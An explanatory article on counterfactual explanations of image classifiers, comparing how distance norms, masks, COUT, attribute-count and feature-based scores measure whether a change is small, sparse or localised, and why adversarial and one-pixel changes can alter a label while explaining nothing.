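# Localised and minimal changes in counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

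## What is a counterfactual image, and what does it mean for its changes to be small or localised?

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a changed version of a picture that the classifier labels differently from the original. The classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the colour values of a picture's pixels, returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, and labels the picture with the most probable class. This output alone doesn't show which features of the picture the label depends on.

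A counterfactual image is a version of an image altered to change a classifier's label to another chosen class, called the target class. It is valid if the classifier does assign it to that class. For example, a search procedure might alter the pixels of a photograph labelled "hummingbird" until the classifier labels it "brambling" (a finch with an orange breast and a short, thick bill). If the bill has become short and the breast orange while the branch and the sky have stayed the same, a viewer learns something about how this classifier tells the two birds apart. An attribution map, the older and more common kind of explanation, scores how much each pixel contributed to the output. It may highlight the bill, but it doesn't show what the bill would have to look like for the label to change.

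The idea comes from work on decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to give people who are subject to an automated decision a statement they could use, such as "if your law school entrance score were 34.0, your predicted grade would be average". They find such a statement by searching for a changed input x′ that minimises

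λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, f(x′) the model's output for the changed one, and y′ the output that the changed input is meant to receive. The squared term is the loss: zero when the output equals the target, and larger the further away it is. The term d is a distance, which grows as x′ departs from x. Both are necessary. With the loss alone, any photograph of a brambling would do, and with the distance alone the best answer would be the original picture. The number λ sets the exchange rate between them. In practice Wachter and his co-authors solve for x′, raise λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target.

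*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) restates this for images, but applies λ to the distance instead of the loss, so a larger λ keeps the result closer to the original. The paper then drops λ, because it has no direct interpretation, and sets a maximum distance instead. Among all images within that distance of the original, it looks for the one to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the target class. This is convenient, but it is a different search, because it makes the classifier as confident as possible within the limit instead of stopping at the smallest change that alters the label.

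Counterfactual changes should be small because unnecessary changes can mislead the reader about what caused a decision. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates this with a loan application. Suppose a higher salary is enough to get the loan, but the explanation shows an applicant with a higher salary and a different gender. The reader will think gender was a cause, although it made no difference. Similarly, a picture that changes both a bird's bill and the branch can make the reader think both mattered when only one did.

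### Why the same search produces adversarial examples

This objective mostly fails on ordinary image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest perturbation r that would move an image x to a chosen label, by minimising c|r| plus the loss of x + r towards that label. Apart from the notation, this is the objective Wachter used four years later. It produced adversarial examples, which are images changed so that the classifier errs, although people see no relevant difference. The perturbations made AlexNet, an influential network of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

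One comparison shows that the size of a change has little to do with its effect on the classifier. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They suspected that the distance function was the problem, since most attacks make small changes to many variables. They also said that x′ should be a picture that could exist, a condition missing from their formula but at least as important as closeness. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two problems are formally the same and differ only in what the inputs mean, since a pixel, unlike a salary, means nothing by itself. Freiesleben disagrees, because an adversarial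 example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual image may be labelled rightly or wrongly. A classifier that never erred would therefore have no adversarial examples, but one could still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9 and learn from it.

Pictures are so prone to this, in his account, because the space of possible pixel arrays is enormous, the training photographs fill a tiny part of it, and photographs of different classes lie far apart. So a nearby point with another label very probably lies in a region that the training data did not cover, where the network's output is unreliable, even though the picture often looks realistic. Searching for the smallest change leads directly to such points.

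One of the two main ways round this is to change the classifier. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst small perturbation of each training picture, rather than on the picture itself. If imperceptible changes no longer move the network's output, a search has to make perceptible ones to raise the score of a class. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) turned horses into zebras this way, using only the gradient of a robust classifier. On a standard network, the same procedure generally gives a grainy version of the original, according to *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019). Boreiko and colleagues compared ordinary and robust versions of ResNet50, a common architecture. The ordinary version reached high confidence in the target class without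 any visible feature of that class appearing in the image, whereas the robust versions reached it only through meaningful changes.

Robust models are often much less accurate than their standard counterparts, and the two in that comparison classify only 57.9% and 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly. A counterfactual image made with a robust network is also evidence about that network, not about the ordinary one somebody may have deployed. Robustness doesn't guarantee that the change will fall on the object, either. With one kind of robust classifier, Santurkar and colleagues found that the horse-to-zebra search failed to give a meaningful translation, and they suspect that a classifier may rely on backgrounds when its task is too easy.

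The other approach leaves the classifier unchanged and restricts the search to plausible pictures with a generative model, a network that has learnt to produce images like those in a dataset. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, trace this approach from autoencoders and generative adversarial networks to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in steps. A typical diffusion method adds noise to the original image until its details are gone, then removes the noise while steering each step towards the target class.

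Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier's output can have accidental bumps even among realistic images, so a counterfactual can look natural and still get its new label from such a bump. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that two well-known diffusion methods, DiME and ACE, flipped the label of most portraits in its sample through faint, low-contrast changes, although the task was blond hair, where one would expect the hair to change visibly. A simple test, used in *Looking in the mirror* (2025), is to blur the counterfactual slightly and classify it again. If the label reverts, the change was probably adversarial. The test is rough because blurring also removes fine texture that may have been a legitimate part of the change.

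### Four properties of a change

Subtracting the original image from the counterfactual image gives a difference map, which shows how much each pixel changed and is usually displayed as a separate grey or coloured image. A mask marks either the pixels that changed, found by applying a threshold to the difference map, or the pixels that a method is allowed to change, in which case the mask exists before the search ends. Some methods use graded masks, with values from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1.

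A difference map can be "small" in several respects, including how strongly the pixels change, how many change, where the changed pixels are, and how many meaningful things change with them. The word "minimal" is often used without distinguishing between these.

Suppose an edit to a 200-by-200-pixel photograph of a bird darkens 400 pixels on the throat by a tenth of the brightness range, producing a dark spot. Darkening the same pixels by four tenths makes the change stronger, but the spot stays the same size and in the same place. The spot could also grow to 900 pixels without getting darker or leaving the throat. If the edit instead darkens 400 pixels by a tenth in thin lines along the edges of the wing and tail feathers, the changed pixels are spread all over the bird, but a viewer would still name one change (the feathers have dark edges). If it lightens a random half of the original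 400 throat pixels by a tenth and darkens the rest by a tenth, the throat looks faintly grainy, with no new feature to name. The difference map is still identical to that of the dark spot, because it records only the size of each change.

Boreiko and colleagues took a picture of a dung beetle that their classifier had mislabelled and searched for changes that would produce the correct label, using three distance measures. With a measure that favours few changes, the search turned a handful of single pixels extreme, unnatural colours. With the usual Euclidean distance, it changed pixels all over the picture, including the background. With a measure between the two, the changes were concentrated on the beetle. The classifier and the target class were the same each time, so the explanations looked different because of the choice of distance measure.

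Counting changed pixels also can't show where a change is or what it means. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) show two portraits whose label has changed from "not smiling" to "smiling", each beside its difference map. In one, the mouth has changed into a smile. In the other, the face is the same but a watermark has become more opaque. Both changes are confined to one part of the picture and concern one thing, so telling them apart requires looking at what changed. The watermark picture is also hard to classify as either a counterfactual image or an adversarial example. The classifier is wrong about it, and the change has nothing to do with smiling, but the change is visible and shows an auditor that the training data probably had a flaw.

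A change is sparse if it alters few units, which may be pixels (pixel sparsity) or meaningful attributes such as a smile or a beard (semantic sparsity). It is localised if it is concentrated in one recognisable part of the image. The dark feather edges are semantically sparse but not localised, while the grain on the throat is localised even though it changes no attribute.

Bender and colleagues make the clearest case for preferring a change to one meaningful feature over the change with the smallest distance from the original image. Suppose a portrait lies close to a classifier's border between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to a mixture of unrelated pixels will move it across the border, and the distance will be smaller than if the mouth were clearly altered. Bender and colleagues would still rather alter the mouth decisively and leave everything else alone. That seems right for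 an explanation, but it gives up minimal distance and requires a definition of a single meaningful feature, which pixels alone don't provide.

Papers define "minimal" differently, so a claim that a counterfactual image is minimal is hard to interpret without knowing the measure. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) defines it as the smallest change to the smallest number of pixels. These two goals can conflict, because changing fewer pixels may require changing each one more. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) refers to the minimal region that alters the decision when changed, which specifies the location and area of the change but not its strength. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) aims for the minimal semantic modification.

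### The usual criteria, and the one that is often missing

Most work on counterfactual images evaluates them by some version of four criteria. Validity is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Realism is how much the result looks like a genuine picture; the standard score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones. Closeness is the distance from the original. Researchers differ most in how they treat sparsity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, groups closeness and sparsity under "minimality" but distinguishes the extent of change from the number of features changed. Jeanneret and colleagues treat the two as one criterion, which they measure on faces partly by whether the person is still recognisable and partly by how many attributes have changed.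 *Looking in the mirror* scores sparsity with a learned measure of how similar two images look, without counting pixels or attributes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* computes sparsity from the difference between the two images in the internal features of a separate network, so a high score means that few features changed.

The criteria are not independent. *Looking in the mirror* found that closeness, sparsity and realism ranked the methods it compared in much the same order, so a method that barely changes the image does well on all three. Methods with high validity, the fourth criterion, tended to produce images further from the original.

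Definitions of a counterfactual image usually don't include localisation. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives three core properties (valid, plausible and close to the original) and introduces localisation only afterwards, as "the final hurdle" in making one. The definition in *FiRe* (2026) comes closer because it requires the image to preserve whatever is irrelevant to the decision, but checking this requires already knowing what is irrelevant. The assumption seems to be that a small, realistic change will also be in the right place. The changes all over the dung beetle picture are evidence against that, and some recent papers state localisation as an explicit aim. Guo and colleagues fault earlier diffusion methods for imprecise localisation, and *CLEAR* (2026) restricts its edits to a part of the image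 that it treats as relevant to the target class.

Measuring localisation requires a reference for where the change ought to be. Boreiko and colleagues used outlines of the objects in ImageNet pictures and computed how much of the change fell inside them. This is a sensible measure for the beetle, but in the portrait it would count a change to the watermark as badly placed, even though that change correctly shows that the classifier relies on the watermark.

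## What do measures of mask size record, and what do they miss?

The simplest measure of a change is the number of changed pixels, written l0. Dividing it by the number of pixels in the picture gives the area share. In both, a pixel that went from black to white counts the same as one that became slightly darker, so researchers also use distances that depend on the strength of the change. If dᵢ is the size of the change at pixel i and the picture has N pixels, the distance l_p is

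l_p = (d₁^p + d₂^p + … + d_N^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the sum of all the changes. With p = 2, it gives the Euclidean distance, which squares the changes and so gives one large change more weight than many small ones with the same total. Boreiko and colleagues used the l1.5 distance, which lies between these two, to keep the change on the dung beetle. For colour pictures, *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to each pixel's red, green and blue values separately.

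If n pixels all change by the same amount a, the formula reduces to a · n^(1/p). Here are three such changes to a picture of 200 by 200 pixels with values from 0 to 1:

| Change | l0 | Area share | l1 | l1.5 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel by 1.0 | 1 | 0.0025% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 pixels by 0.1 | 100 | 0.25% | 10 | about 2.15 | 1 |
| 40,000 pixels by 0.005 | 40,000 | 100% | 200 | about 5.85 | 1 |

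The three changes have the same l2 norm, although the first turns a black pixel white and the last makes the whole picture half a percent brighter, which nobody would notice. The l1 norm of the last change is 200 times that of the first.

The dung beetle pictures came out so differently because each norm distributes the change differently across pixels. Suppose the target class's score rises by gᵢ for each unit of change at pixel i, and a search must raise the score by a fixed amount. If it minimises l1, it puts the whole change into the pixel with the largest gᵢ, and moves on to the next pixel only when that one can't change any further. If it minimises l2, it changes every pixel in proportion to gᵢ. If it minimises l1.5, it changes them in proportion to the square of gᵢ, so most of the change falls on the influential pixels, but their neighbours change too. Real networks are not linear,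 so this holds only for small steps.

A distance also means little without the picture's size and range of values. Doubling the width and height turns each pixel into four, which multiplies l0 and l1 by 4, l1.5 by about 2.5 and l2 by 2, while the area share stays the same. Luu and colleagues report an average l1 of 7,776 for turning one cat breed into another in 512 by 512 pixel pictures. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is an average change of about 0.01 per colour value, which could come from a faint change everywhere or a strong change to one part of the cat.

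### Why moving the changed pixels makes no difference

None of these measures depends on where the changed pixels are. To prove it, take any difference map and move its values to other pixels, using each value exactly once. If π is the rule that reorders the pixels, the new change at pixel i is d_π(i), and

d_π(1)^p + … + d_π(N)^p = d₁^p + … + d_N^p

because both sides add up the same numbers in a different order. The sums are equal, so their roots are equal too, and l_p has not changed. Nor has the number of values above zero, so l0 and the area share also stay the same.

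The dark spot on the bird's throat changes 400 pixels by a tenth of the brightness range, which gives an l0 of 400, an area share of 1%, an l1 of 40 and an l2 of 2. Scattering those 400 changes over the sky, the branch and the bird would leave all four numbers the same, as well as any other score computed only from the list of values, such as the average, the maximum or a histogram. A score that detects scattering has to use the positions of the pixels, as connected-component measures do.

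The proof means that a low average l1 or a small mask is no evidence that a method's changes are localised. It concerns only the measures. The classifier would probably respond differently to the scattered pixels, and the rearranged picture might not even be valid.

### From a difference map to a mask

Thresholding a difference map at t gives a mask of every pixel whose change is larger than t. Raising t can only remove pixels, so the mask at a higher threshold always lies inside the mask at a lower one.

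A threshold of zero is seldom useful with modern methods. A diffusion model redraws the picture and changes the value of almost every pixel, at least slightly, so counting every pixel that differs would give nearly the whole picture. Luu and colleagues tune part of their model for each picture so that it reproduces the background. The background in their finished counterfactual images looks unaltered, but they still measure a mean squared error of 0.0081 per background pixel.

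Suppose a generator shifts every pixel of the bird photograph by about 0.01 and also changes 400 pixels on the throat, 25 of them by 0.4 and the rest by 0.1. The mask covers the whole picture at a threshold of zero, 1% of it at 0.05, and about 0.06% at 0.2. All three sizes are correct for the same edit, so a mask size means little unless its threshold is also given.

Some procedures divide the difference map by its largest value before applying a threshold, so the mask depends on the single most extreme pixel. If the largest change in the map is 0.4, on the throat, a relative threshold of 0.5 keeps the pixels that changed by more than 0.2. If one stray pixel elsewhere changed by 1.0, the cutoff rises to 0.5 and the throat disappears from the mask.

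Another option is to mark a fixed share of pixels. Guo and colleagues mark the 5% of pixels with the strongest classifier gradients when editing smiles and the 10% with the strongest when editing age, then widen the marked areas slightly. These masks limit where the edit may go. The researchers chose the masks' size, so it doesn't show that the classifier needed only 5% of the face.

Luu and colleagues also fix the mask before the edit, by thresholding an attribution map for the original class. They compared two thresholds on 100 random images. At a threshold of 0.5, every counterfactual image was valid. Raising it to 0.7 made the region smaller, but only 95% of the counterfactual images were valid and the search needed far more steps. They say that having to choose the threshold by hand is a drawback of their method.

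### COUT: how soon the decision changes

Pixel distances don't involve the classifier at all. COUT (counterfactual transition), which Saeed Khorram and Li Fuxin introduced in 2022, does. It measures how early the decision changes when the counterfactual image replaces the original bit by bit, starting with the pixels that changed most. As Luu and colleagues set it out, the calculation has four steps:

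1. Compute the difference map, scale it to values from 0 to 1, and sort the pixels from the largest change to the smallest.
2. Divide the sorted pixels into T groups. Starting from the original image x₀, copy in the first group from the counterfactual image to get x₁, then the second to get x₂, and so on until x_T is the complete counterfactual image.
3. At every stage, record the probability that the classifier gives to the original class and to the target class. For each class, average the probability over the whole transition, using the mean of the two endpoints for every step. This is the area under the class's curve, and it lies between 0 and 1.
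4. Subtract the area for the original class from the area for the target class.

COUT lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the transition takes four steps. If the probability of the target class goes 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, its area is 0.75, the area of the original class is 0.25, and COUT is 0.5. If it goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, the areas swap and COUT is −0.5. Both counterfactual images are valid and end with the same target probability, but in the first, the most strongly changed quarter of the pixels was enough to change the label.

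COUT therefore penalises strong but irrelevant changes. If an edit repaints the branch as well as the bird's bill, the branch pixels are inserted early and delay the change of label. COUT hardly penalises faint, irrelevant changes all over the picture, since those are inserted after the label has changed. A faint but decisive change is also inserted late, which lowers the score. The intermediate pictures, with patches of one image pasted into another, are unlike any photograph the classifier was trained on, so its probabilities for them may not be reliable.

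A high COUT doesn't show that the change is small, meaningful or in one place. Guo and colleagues tested their method, MaskDiME, on adding a smile, with parts of the method switched off. The variant with strong guidance from the classifier and no mask had the best COUT, 0.96, against 0.87 for the full method. But it also changed 5.71 facial attributes on average, against 2.78, and its images had visible artefacts. Luu and colleagues list COUT among the measures of sparsity, whereas Guo and colleagues present it as a measure of "decision consistency". The second description fits better, because COUT depends on the classifier's output, and an adversarial example would score highly if its strongest pixels were enough to fool the classifier.

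### Scores based on features and attributes

To measure changes in the picture's content more directly, researchers compare the two images after another network has processed them. SimSiam similarity (S³) uses a network trained on images without labels. The network turns each image into a vector of feature values, and S³ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The score compares image content as this particular network represents it and doesn't use the classifier under study. Because S³ is a single number, it can't show which features changed or where.

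S³ can also miss the change altogether. Guo and colleagues compared methods on street scenes, where the classifier decides whether to drive on or slow down. Two versions of an earlier method called ACE had an S³ of 1.0 after rounding, yet 99.9% of their images changed the decision. The edits may have altered something small and relevant, such as the colour of a traffic light, or they may have been adversarial, and S³ would be close to 1 in either case.

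The mean number of attribute changes (MNAC) is the most direct measure of semantic sparsity. A separate network checks each face for a list of attributes such as a beard, glasses or lipstick, and an attribute counts as present if the network's output for it exceeds a threshold β. MNAC is the number of attributes present in one image of a pair but absent in the other, averaged over all pairs. It covers only labelled attributes, so it would miss the watermark in Delzer and Bender's portrait or a new background. A slight thinning of a beard counts as a full change if it moves the output across β, and as zero otherwise.

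An MNAC can be too low, although papers treat lower values as better. An edit that makes a face look younger ought to change at least one attribute, age. Luu and colleagues report an average of 0.84 for this task, the best in their comparison. Each image's count is a whole number, so an average below one means that the attribute network detected no change in some images. If age was on its list of attributes, either those edits failed or the two networks classify age differently. An adversarial example that affected only the classifier would have an MNAC of zero, the best possible score.

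Correlation difference (CD) accounts for the way attributes occur together. Smiling faces tend to have raised cheekbones, for example, so an edit that adds a smile might reasonably change both, which MNAC would count as two changes. CD measures how much each attribute's correlation with the attribute being edited differs between the original and counterfactual images, then sums these differences over all attributes. Guo and colleagues describe it as a check on whether the changes stay consistent with the correlations in the training data. Like MNAC, CD concerns meaning and depends on labels.

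A method can score well on MNAC and poorly on CD. Guo and colleagues list both for seven methods that edit smiles in high-resolution portraits, and the three that change the fewest attributes have the three highest (worst) CDs. They suggest that confining the edit to a region may have raised CD in their own method. A low CD may not make an explanation better. If a classifier for blond hair relies on a person's sex because the two were correlated in its training data, an image that changes only the hair is more informative than one that preserves the correlation.

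Counterfactual latent divergence comes from research on counterfactual image generation, where there is no classifier to explain. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) studies images that show what would follow if some attribute were different, given a model of which attributes cause which. The score compares the original and counterfactual images in a latent space, the compressed description that a generative model works with. Unlike a pixel distance, which is best at zero, it favours a counterfactual image that is far enough from the original's class but closer to the original than other real images of the new class are. This rules out both an imperceptible change and a complete replacement, but not a change of the right size to the wrong thing, because a distance in latent space doesn't identify what changed.

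The same benchmark gives a reason to use measures other than pixel differences. Melistas and colleagues had each model reproduce a picture without any requested change, once and then ten times in a row, and compared the result with the original. On natural photographs, the l1 distance between pixels was not an informative measure of the damage. They added LPIPS, a learned score of how different two images look, and found that it agreed with what they saw.

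Hoyer sparsity measures how unevenly a change is distributed over several features. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* applies it to the difference Δ between the two images in the output of a separate network with d features:

(√d − l1(Δ) / l2(Δ)) / (√d − 1)

The score is 1 if only one feature changed, because the ratio of l1 to l2 is then 1, and 0 if all d features changed equally, because the ratio is then √d. For portraits the paper uses only two features, how blond the hair is and how male the face looks. An edit that shifts blondness by 0.9 and maleness by 0.3 has an l1 of 1.2 and an l2 of about 0.95, so it scores about 0.36. An edit a tenth as strong, with shifts of 0.09 and 0.03, gets the same score, so the score doesn't show whether a change is faint or clear.

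The rearrangement argument also applies here, because swapping the entries of Δ leaves both distances unchanged. An edit that changes only the hair and one that changes only the person's sex both score 1, so Hoyer sparsity shows that one feature changed but not which one. Because it covers only two features here, it also misses changes to anything else in the picture, such as age or the background. The paper acknowledges that the average includes only the counterfactual images that changed the label, so a method that succeeds on a single easy picture and fails on all the others can have an excellent score. Something close to this happened in the paper's test on synthetic pictures of a square, where the method with the highest sparsity, 87.7%, changed the decision in a way that a second classifier confirmed for only 6.9% of the pictures.

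### What happened when researchers compared the scores

The best-known demonstration that no single score is enough came before diffusion methods became dominant. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) tested whether the usual scores sensibly ranked three methods that produce visibly different results. The first, a search by Wachter and colleagues, makes small, scattered changes to the pixels. The second guides a similar search with an autoencoder, but its images looked no better. The third, by Hvilshøj and colleagues, uses an invertible generative network and makes larger, more realistic changes.

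The first test used an artificial dataset in which the label depends only on ten coloured pixels in the top left corner, not on the handwritten digit. The generative method changed the ten pixels, left the digit alone, and scored best on every measure. Its distance, measured as the sum of l1 and l2, was 6.8, compared with 11.6 for Wachter's method. Distance was a good guide here because the right change was also the smallest.

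On ordinary handwritten digits, the distances were 16 for Wachter's method, 43 for the autoencoder method and 99 for the generative one, so the methods with smaller distances gave less readable results. In one example of turning a 7 into a 9, a counterfactual that still looked like a 7 had a distance about ten times smaller than one that looked like a 9. A version of the Fréchet Inception Distance, which should reward realism, also rated Wachter's images above the generative ones on digits, but it ranked the methods correctly on photographs of faces. Two other realism scores, both based on autoencoders, separated the methods on digits but were almost identical for all three on faces. One of these scores also rated an almost entirely black picture as more interpretable than a recognisable 8, presumably because a black picture is easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct.

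Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed two additional measures. The oracle score is the share of counterfactual images to which a second, separately trained classifier gives the same label as the first. They reasoned that an adversarial change exploits the quirks of one network and usually fails on another. On digits, the second classifier agreed with the first on 93% of the generative images, 73% of those from Wachter's method and 38% of those from the autoencoder method. The Label Variation Score uses a separate classifier for each of several labels and measures how much each classifier's output shifts. Adding make-up to a face should shift the output for "make-up" and probably "lipstick", but not "smiling". Unlike MNAC, this score shows which attributes changed, though the reader must decide which of them should have changed.

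I would not rely on this study's ranking of the methods, because the generative method explained a different network from the other two, and the people who proposed the new scores also invented the method that did best on them. But neither issue affects the counterexamples. The 7 that still looks like a 7 is a problem for the distance measure regardless of who produced the image.

The study acknowledges that some adversarial changes fool both classifiers, which weakens the oracle score. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses a similar check and warns that a pattern would pass the check if it fooled every network trained on the same data.

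Comparing scores between papers is harder still. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same counterfactual images twice, once with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and once with values from 0 to 1, retraining the scoring networks each time. One of the autoencoder scores rose more than fourfold for Wachter's method. The same method scored best in both ranges, but comparing one method's score from the first range with another's from the second could have given the wrong ranking. Papers still report very different scores for the same method. On the task of turning cougars into cheetahs and back, Luu and colleagues report an S³ of 0.30 for DVCE, while Guo and colleagues quote 0.70 from an earlier paper. These scores imply very different amounts of change to the picture, though differences in image size and in the classifier may account for the gap.

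### Which measures recent papers use

Papers from 2025 and 2026 report different measures. Luu and colleagues report the pixel distances l1, l1.5 and l2 on ImageNet, along with S³ and COUT, and use MNAC, CD and COUT for faces. Guo and colleagues (2026) report all of these except the pixel distances, which they use only as a term in the objective that guides their edits. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) leaves out pixel distances, LPIPS and the Fréchet Inception Distance. It objects to closeness for the reason Bender and colleagues illustrated with the portrait near the border between "smiling" and "serious".

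That paper gives most weight to a score called Gain, which measures usefulness instead of size. The researchers retrain a faulty classifier using the counterfactual images, test it on real photographs in which the misleading feature no longer predicts the label, and compute how much of the gap to perfect accuracy the retraining closed. An adversarial change should contribute nothing, since it teaches the classifier nothing about the subject. Gain is coarse, though. It depends on whoever sorts the counterfactual images for retraining, and on an easy dataset a few reasonable images may produce a large improvement. It also describes a whole set of images, so it doesn't show whether any particular image changed the right thing.

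## Why can the sparsest change that alters a decision explain nothing?

A change can't be sparser than one pixel, and one pixel is sometimes enough to change a classifier's label. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) looked for such pixels in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Their main search began with 400 random candidates, each with a position and a colour. Every round mixed existing candidates to make 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaced an old one if it moved the classifier's output further in the desired direction. The search used only the classifier's output probabilities.

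These are the shares of pictures whose label changed:

| Network | Original CIFAR-10 | Kaggle version | Kaggle version, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 22.6% | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Network in Network | 35.2% | 72.9% | 41.7% |
| VGG16 | 31.4% | 63.5% | 15.6% |

The original dataset gives the better estimate. The other version comes from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and contains blurred, rotated and noisy pictures. Su and colleagues also attacked Kaggle pictures that the network had already misclassified, but on the original dataset they attacked only correctly classified ones. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up, also uses only correctly classified pictures. The Kaggle pictures were easy to relabel. For two of the networks, trying 100 random one-pixel changes on each picture relabelled more than 40% of them (last column).

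Larger pictures were harder to attack, but changing one pixel out of 51,529 still altered AlexNet's label for 16.04% of 150 ImageNet pictures. The new label had an average probability of only about 23%, because the search aimed to lower the probability of the correct class, not to raise that of any particular other class.

Changing a single pixel in one CIFAR-10 picture of a dog could make a network assign it to any of the other nine classes, each time with close to 100% confidence. Used as counterfactual explanations, the nine altered images would correctly show that one pixel can change the network's output to "truck" or "frog", but they wouldn't help anyone understand how the network distinguishes dogs from trucks in ordinary photographs.

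On average, the successful attacks on the Kaggle pictures moved each colour channel of the pixel by between 123 and 145 steps out of 255, about half the available range. This change is large enough for a viewer who looks closely to find the pixel, but the viewer still learns nothing from it.

The sparsest change is also not necessarily unique. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a search for single pixels that can change the label of a handwritten digit, in images of 784 pixels each. The search found one such pixel in a picture of a 2 and 47 in a picture of a 7. Each of those 47 changes alters only one pixel, so sparsity gives no reason to show one over another. The search also found pairs of pixels that changed the label together, although neither pixel did so alone. Such a pair is minimal because neither pixel can be dropped, but it is no easier to interpret than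 a single pixel.

These results are still useful for judging how fragile a classifier is. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) cites later attacks on pathology images and facial-expression recognition systems, where fragility matters a good deal. But finding a fragile spot in the classifier's output does not show which features the classifier normally relies on.

### How the budget decides where the change goes

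Elliott (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, asked why adversarial perturbations don't fall on objects. A common answer is that pictures have so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them add up to a large effect. Su and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this argument that accumulation may not be necessary, since changing one pixel can be enough. Both can be right, because a network may be sensitive to faint changes everywhere and also to strong changes in a few places. The distance measure determines which of these a search finds.

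The choice of distance measure was the main subject of Boreiko and colleagues in 2022, before diffusion models became the usual tool for making counterfactual images. The largest distance that their search allows is its budget. If the classifier responded in a straight line, with the target score rising at the rate wᵢ when pixel i changes, the best change within an l_p budget would be

size of the change at pixel i = (|wᵢ| / (p · μ))^(1/(p − 1))

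where μ is a number chosen so that the total exactly uses up the budget, and no pixel may go beyond black or white. The exponent 1/(p − 1) accounts for the difference between the norms. It is 1 for l2 and 2 for l1.5, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

Suppose that in the 200-by-200-pixel photograph of the bird, each of the 400 throat pixels has ten times the influence of each of the other 39,600. Under l2, only 9% of the total change falls on the throat, because the other pixels are individually weak but numerous. Under l1.5, each throat pixel changes a hundred times as much as any other pixel, and the throat gets 50% of the change. Under l1, it gets all of it. In a real picture, the throat pixels would differ slightly in influence, so an l1 search would push the most influential one to its limit before changing the next. Single pixels therefore end up with extreme colours, even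 when the search has found the right part of the bird.

Boreiko and colleagues chose p = 1.5 as a compromise because they found l1 too sparse and l2 not sparse enough. The value does not follow from the formula. With p = 1.4, the exponent would be 2.5 and the change would be somewhat more concentrated.

The l1.5 distance also needed a new search algorithm. The standard method takes a step that raises the target probability and, if the step has left the budget, moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. That correction is easy to compute for l1 and l2, but there is no efficient way to do it for l1.5. Boreiko and colleagues used the Frank-Wolfe method instead, which never leaves the budget:

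1. Compute the influence wᵢ of every pixel on the target class at the current image.
2. Use the formula to find the allowed image that would be best if these influences stayed constant.
3. Move part of the way from the current image towards that image, and repeat.

Any image on the line between two allowed images is also allowed, so the result needs no correction. The influences change along the way, so the method moves only part of the distance and then recomputes them. Boreiko and colleagues adjust the length of each move to the progress of the search, run the search for 75 rounds, and restart it from five random points.

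### Is the change on the object?

Boreiko and colleagues measured where the changes fell in 2,048 ImageNet pictures with known object outlines. They computed the expected distance of the change from the object, the share of the change that lay on the object, and the overlap between the changed region and the object. The overlap was 0.05 for l1, 0.38 for l1.5 and 0.35 for l2.

In one example, the search had to turn a Samoyed, a large white dog, into a Pomeranian, a small dog that is often orange. The expected distance of the changes from the dog was 0.04 for l1, 2.85 for l1.5 and 77.82 for l2. The l1 change was almost perfectly localised by this measure, but it showed little of the new breed because it consisted of scattered extreme pixels, which don't look like a Pomeranian's coat or face.

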